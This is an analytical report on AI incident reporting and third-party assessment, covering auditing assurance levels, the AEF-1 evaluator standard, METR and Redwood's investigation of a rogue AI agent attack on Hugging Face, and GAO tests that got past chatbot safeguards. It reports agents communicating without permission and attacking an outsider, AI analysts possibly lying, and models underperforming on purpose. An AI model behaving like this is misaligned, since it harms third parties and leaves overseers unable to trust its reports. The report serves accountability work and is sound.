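Confidential and public reports support different claims. Suppose an industry has 1,000 incidents in a year, and companies might report 20 of them if they were named publicly, or 400 if their names were kept confidential. The 20 public reports would be better evidence that particular failures happen, because victims, competitors and journalists could contradict a false account. The 400 confidential reports would better indicate which failures are common, but only the body running the scheme could judge whether they were honest.

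Neither figure would give a rate on its own, and confidential reports might increase only because companies trusted the scheme more. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the authorities, so the number of reports is close to the number of collisions. There is no comparable estimate for AI incidents.

The case for confidentiality is strongest for near misses, where there may be no victim and a company worried about the consequences can easily say nothing. The case is much weaker when an AI system has attacked an outsider, as Gemini did, because the victim has an interest in a full account. Aviation treats near misses and accidents differently. NASA protects people who report hazards, while the National Transportation Safety Board, which also has no power to punish, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

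A confidential scheme can still publish summary figures. MITRE could announce each year how many incidents its members had shared, how many were duplicates, and how many organisations took part, without identifying anyone. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of the original reports to check whether the summary was fair.

California's first yearly summary, due from January 2027, will show how much a government is willing to release about AI incidents. SB 53 requires anonymised, combined information about the incidents that the emergency office has reviewed, excluding anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. It does not explicitly require the number of reports received. If the office publishes only the incidents it reviewed, a tester's report that it chose not to review might not be counted.

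## Standards for independent assessment

A customer who reads that a bank's chatbot passed a security test can seldom judge whether the vendor was honest or competent, but could still rely on the report if someone else were able to check it. An outsider could repeat part of the test, as an engineering college did with pollution readings in Gujarat, or the vendor could publish enough detail for a rival to find its mistakes. Most AI assessments allow neither check, and several groups have proposed rules to change this.

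### The auditing proposal of January 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed plan for the leading labs. Outside auditors would check a lab's claims about safety and security using confidential information the lab shares with them. The public would read the auditors' conclusions, much as investors read an accountant's opinion without seeing the invoices.

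According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments use only public information and public products. These assessments can expose flaws, but outsiders rarely learn the exact test conditions or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Labs that grant deeper access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The lab can also influence the timing and scope of the test and what the assessors publish.

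The plan defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about particular systems | The best of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced labs |
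| AAL-3 | Auditors make fewer assumptions still and cover the full range of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result | Not yet feasible |

If AAL-1 is the best of current practice, most existing assessments fall short of even the lowest level. At AAL-1, auditors must still take a lot on trust. A lab could give them an unusually cautious version of a model, and they could test it carefully, report honestly and still be wrong about the version the public uses. Auditors at higher levels would have more records to check the lab's statements against.

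Depending on the level, auditors might need to see a model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company uses its computers, and minutes of safety decisions. They might also interview staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose making financial ties public and standardising contracts so that a lab could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between labs and audit firms, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit, but do not choose one.

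Every audit report would have the same structure, covering scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The lab could correct factual errors in the draft. Its board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might get a redacted version. Each finding would also list the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions change. A finding about the bank's chatbot, for example, might lapse as soon as the bank switched models.

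Some of the plan's nearly 50 contributors work for organisations that could gain business from it, including Apollo Research, which evaluates models, and the testing company UL Solutions. This is a reason for caution about their case for more auditing, but it matters less for their description of the labs' power over what assessments cover and what gets published. OpenAI's terms for its most prominent outside investigation later supported that description.

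### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of organisations that test AI systems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including METR, Transluce, the research institute RAND and Brundage's own institute, AVERI. The Forum has adopted a short standard called AEF-1, and the European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions.

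*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises what AEF-1 requires. Evaluators must at least be able to ask the model any question, and ideally they can examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results, and be open about how they worked.

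An evaluation that meets these conditions gave its testers a fair chance to do good work, but it may still be bad because AEF-1 sets no minimum skill level. The Forum's support for AEF-1 does not independently confirm the January plan, since at least four people helped write both documents.

The events of summer 2026 do not seem to have changed the text, since *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still cited the version of 4 December 2025 in November. But expectations of what investigators should see after an incident grew. In late July, METR described the access it thought investigators needed, which according to The Decoder included searching a model's training data for earlier cases of similar behaviour. METR also thought it would help to retrain models without parts of that data to see which parts had caused the behaviour.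 On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but on narrower terms.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, carried out the six-day investigation at OpenAI's invitation. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no fee.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one requested by OpenAI about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. That left out earlier cases, from May onwards, in which agents had communicated without permission, and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

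Within those limits, the investigators had unusually deep access. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the model that had played the largest part because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

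OpenAI's first selection of transcripts shows how the choice of evidence can affect a conclusion. OpenAI found these transcripts, about 285 in total, by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way will mostly contain agents that took part, so on its own it could have made participation look almost universal. The later, larger set included agents that had merely used the shared message board. Of roughly 1,200 such agents, about 700 (58%) joined the attack.

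METR also tested whether the larger set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity. The sample can support about that strong a claim, because even a perfect result of 100 out of 100 gives a Wilson interval that starts at 96%. Still, METR checked the evidence that OpenAI had supplied, and few published assessments include such a check.

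The analysis was the weakest part of the assessment. Three people had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR reports that its AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and that it could not rule out that they had lied. Using another developer's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential data.

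OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim quotations in the public one. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. METR disclosed all this on the first pages, and stated that the report noted any other removals that were important to its conclusions. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future had affected some editing decisions.

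Forlini (2026) called METR and Redwood "independent research firms" in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They were independently owned, but they did not fully control their questions or the text of their reports. AEF-1 covers evaluations, so it may not apply to an incident investigation. Under its conditions, though, this investigation would do well on access but poorly on control over scope and presentation.

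OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It credits METR and Redwood with informing its analysis and the security company CrowdStrike with helping to validate key findings, so where OpenAI and METR agree, they are partly relying on the same work. METR's report is strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It cannot show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, because that question was outside the report's scope.

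### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots without telling their developers. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, had asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI tools. The GAO therefore had no obligation to the labs, although Hassan, who requested the work, favours legislation on the subject.

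GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes one test each of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which the testers used as ordinary customers could. They asked two of the chatbots for help with a violent attack and the other two for help with causing economic damage. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but common techniques got past all of them. Each chatbot produced a plan in under 12 hours, and experts GAO consulted judged the plans workable.

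The GAO did not need a lab's permission to publish. For safety, it withheld its prompts and the dangerous parts of the answers. It also concealed which chatbot had produced which plan. The developers got a chance to respond, and the GAO printed their statements in its report.

The same test can yield two true but very different descriptions. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts. It counted about a third of the answers as harmless, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something safer. That leaves almost no room for harmful answers, yet the GAO obtained a terror plan. Either the fractions were very rough, or the plan was assembled from answers that each looked harmless. In the second case, a judge that scored each answer separately would miss the harm.

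The GAO's tests are good evidence that such requests can succeed, but they cannot show how often, since a single success in a single test is consistent with a true rate as low as 21% by the Wilson method. The tests also cannot rank the four products, because the GAO did not give them all the same task, and Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their products since the spring, but the tests cannot show whether they did.

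The GAO's claim about speed needs more support than its claim about safeguards. The agency acknowledges that the information was not new, but argues that the chatbots assembled it in hours when a person would have needed weeks or months. To measure that difference, the GAO would have needed to give similar people the same task without a chatbot. Its summary doesn't mention such a comparison, and it cautions that the time needed depends on the topic and the user's experience.

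### Objections

Good assessments are expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, excluding salaries. Charities have paid for much independent work, but Tech Policy Press published an argument that their support is too unpredictable and that the leading labs should pay into a common fund, which their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. A shared fund would weaken the link between what a lab pays and the result it gets, as the central fund in Gujarat did. But the labs could still cut the whole budget if they disliked the findings, unless a law or a long contract fixed their contributions.

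Some results are also too dangerous to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, repeat it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, it also advises evaluators to withhold things such as working jailbreaks and data about biological weapons. That danger is a good reason to keep the GAO's prompts private, but it does not justify hiding the number of prompts, the date or the rule for success, none of which would help an attacker. A second team could inspect the withheld material in confidence and publish only whether it agreed.

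There may not be enough qualified testers to do all this. METR, for example, helps to set standards through the Forum, investigated OpenAI and Anthropic, and was due to review the AI Security Institute's own incident. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small firms form consortia to combine their skills, and that an accreditation programme help buyers recognise competent firms. Governments are also trying to spread good methods. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links public bodies in nine countries and the EU, published guidance for third-party evaluators.

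Training more people will not be enough if they lack the equipment. Adan and colleagues found that in three joint exercises by the same network, the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute built new tests on fraud and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. Adan and colleagues conclude that evaluators who design a test but do not control the computers, money or model access it requires are at most partly independent. They count computing credits from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, even METR's position at OpenAI was precarious.

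Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose an overseer with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their accreditation, so accreditation probably needs to be combined with unannounced checks of finished audits. The January plan calls for funders to pay for independent reviews of audit quality, and publishing those reviews may do more than accreditation to keep auditors careful.

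The hardest objection to answer is that labs can refuse access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), most outsiders can only send prompts and read the answers. It cites METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR warned that it could not have detected a model deliberately underperforming.

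Brundage and colleagues suggest putting pressure on labs through their customers, for instance by having governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. Lawmakers could go further and give investigators a right of entry after serious incidents, so that they need not negotiate their questions with the company under investigation. Covert testing needs no permission, but it reaches only the products that a lab releases. Until the rules change, assessors can at least publish a list of the access they requested and did not get.

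### What a report should state

Much of this depends on labs and governments, but any vendor can improve its next report without waiting for them. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template that covers the assessors' pay, conflicts of interest, access and resources, and OWASP's guide for buyers asks for logs that can replay an attack. A reader who wants to weigh a result needs at least these eight items:

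- **Funder:** who paid, including in free computing or access, and what else the assessor sells to them.
- **Scope:** what the testers could attack, what they had to leave alone, and who decided.
- **System version:** the exact model, settings and safeguards, and the dates of the test.
- **Number of tests:** the number of goals and the number of attempts at each.
- **Success rule:** what counted as a success, who or what judged it, and how often that judge makes mistakes.
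- **Unsuccessful tests:** the attacks that failed, with enough detail to show how hard the testers tried.
- **Client edits:** what the client asked to change or remove, and what the assessor agreed to.
- **Raw evidence:** which logs exist, who may see them, and why others may not.

One paragraph could cover all eight items for an invented test of a bank's chatbot. The bank paid for the test and limited it to the customer chatbot, leaving out the mobile app. Testers with ordinary accounts attacked version 2.3, with its filters on, from 2 to 13 March. They made ten attempts at each of 40 goals. An attempt succeeded if the chatbot revealed another customer's data, and two people checked every apparent success and a random tenth of the failures. Eleven attempts succeeded, across six goals, and the other 389 failed, including every attempt to plant instructions in an uploaded document. After reading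 the draft, the bank requested three changes, and the vendor accepted one, which lowered a rating from high to medium. The bank's regulator may read the full log, but the public may not, because two of the flaws have not been fixed.
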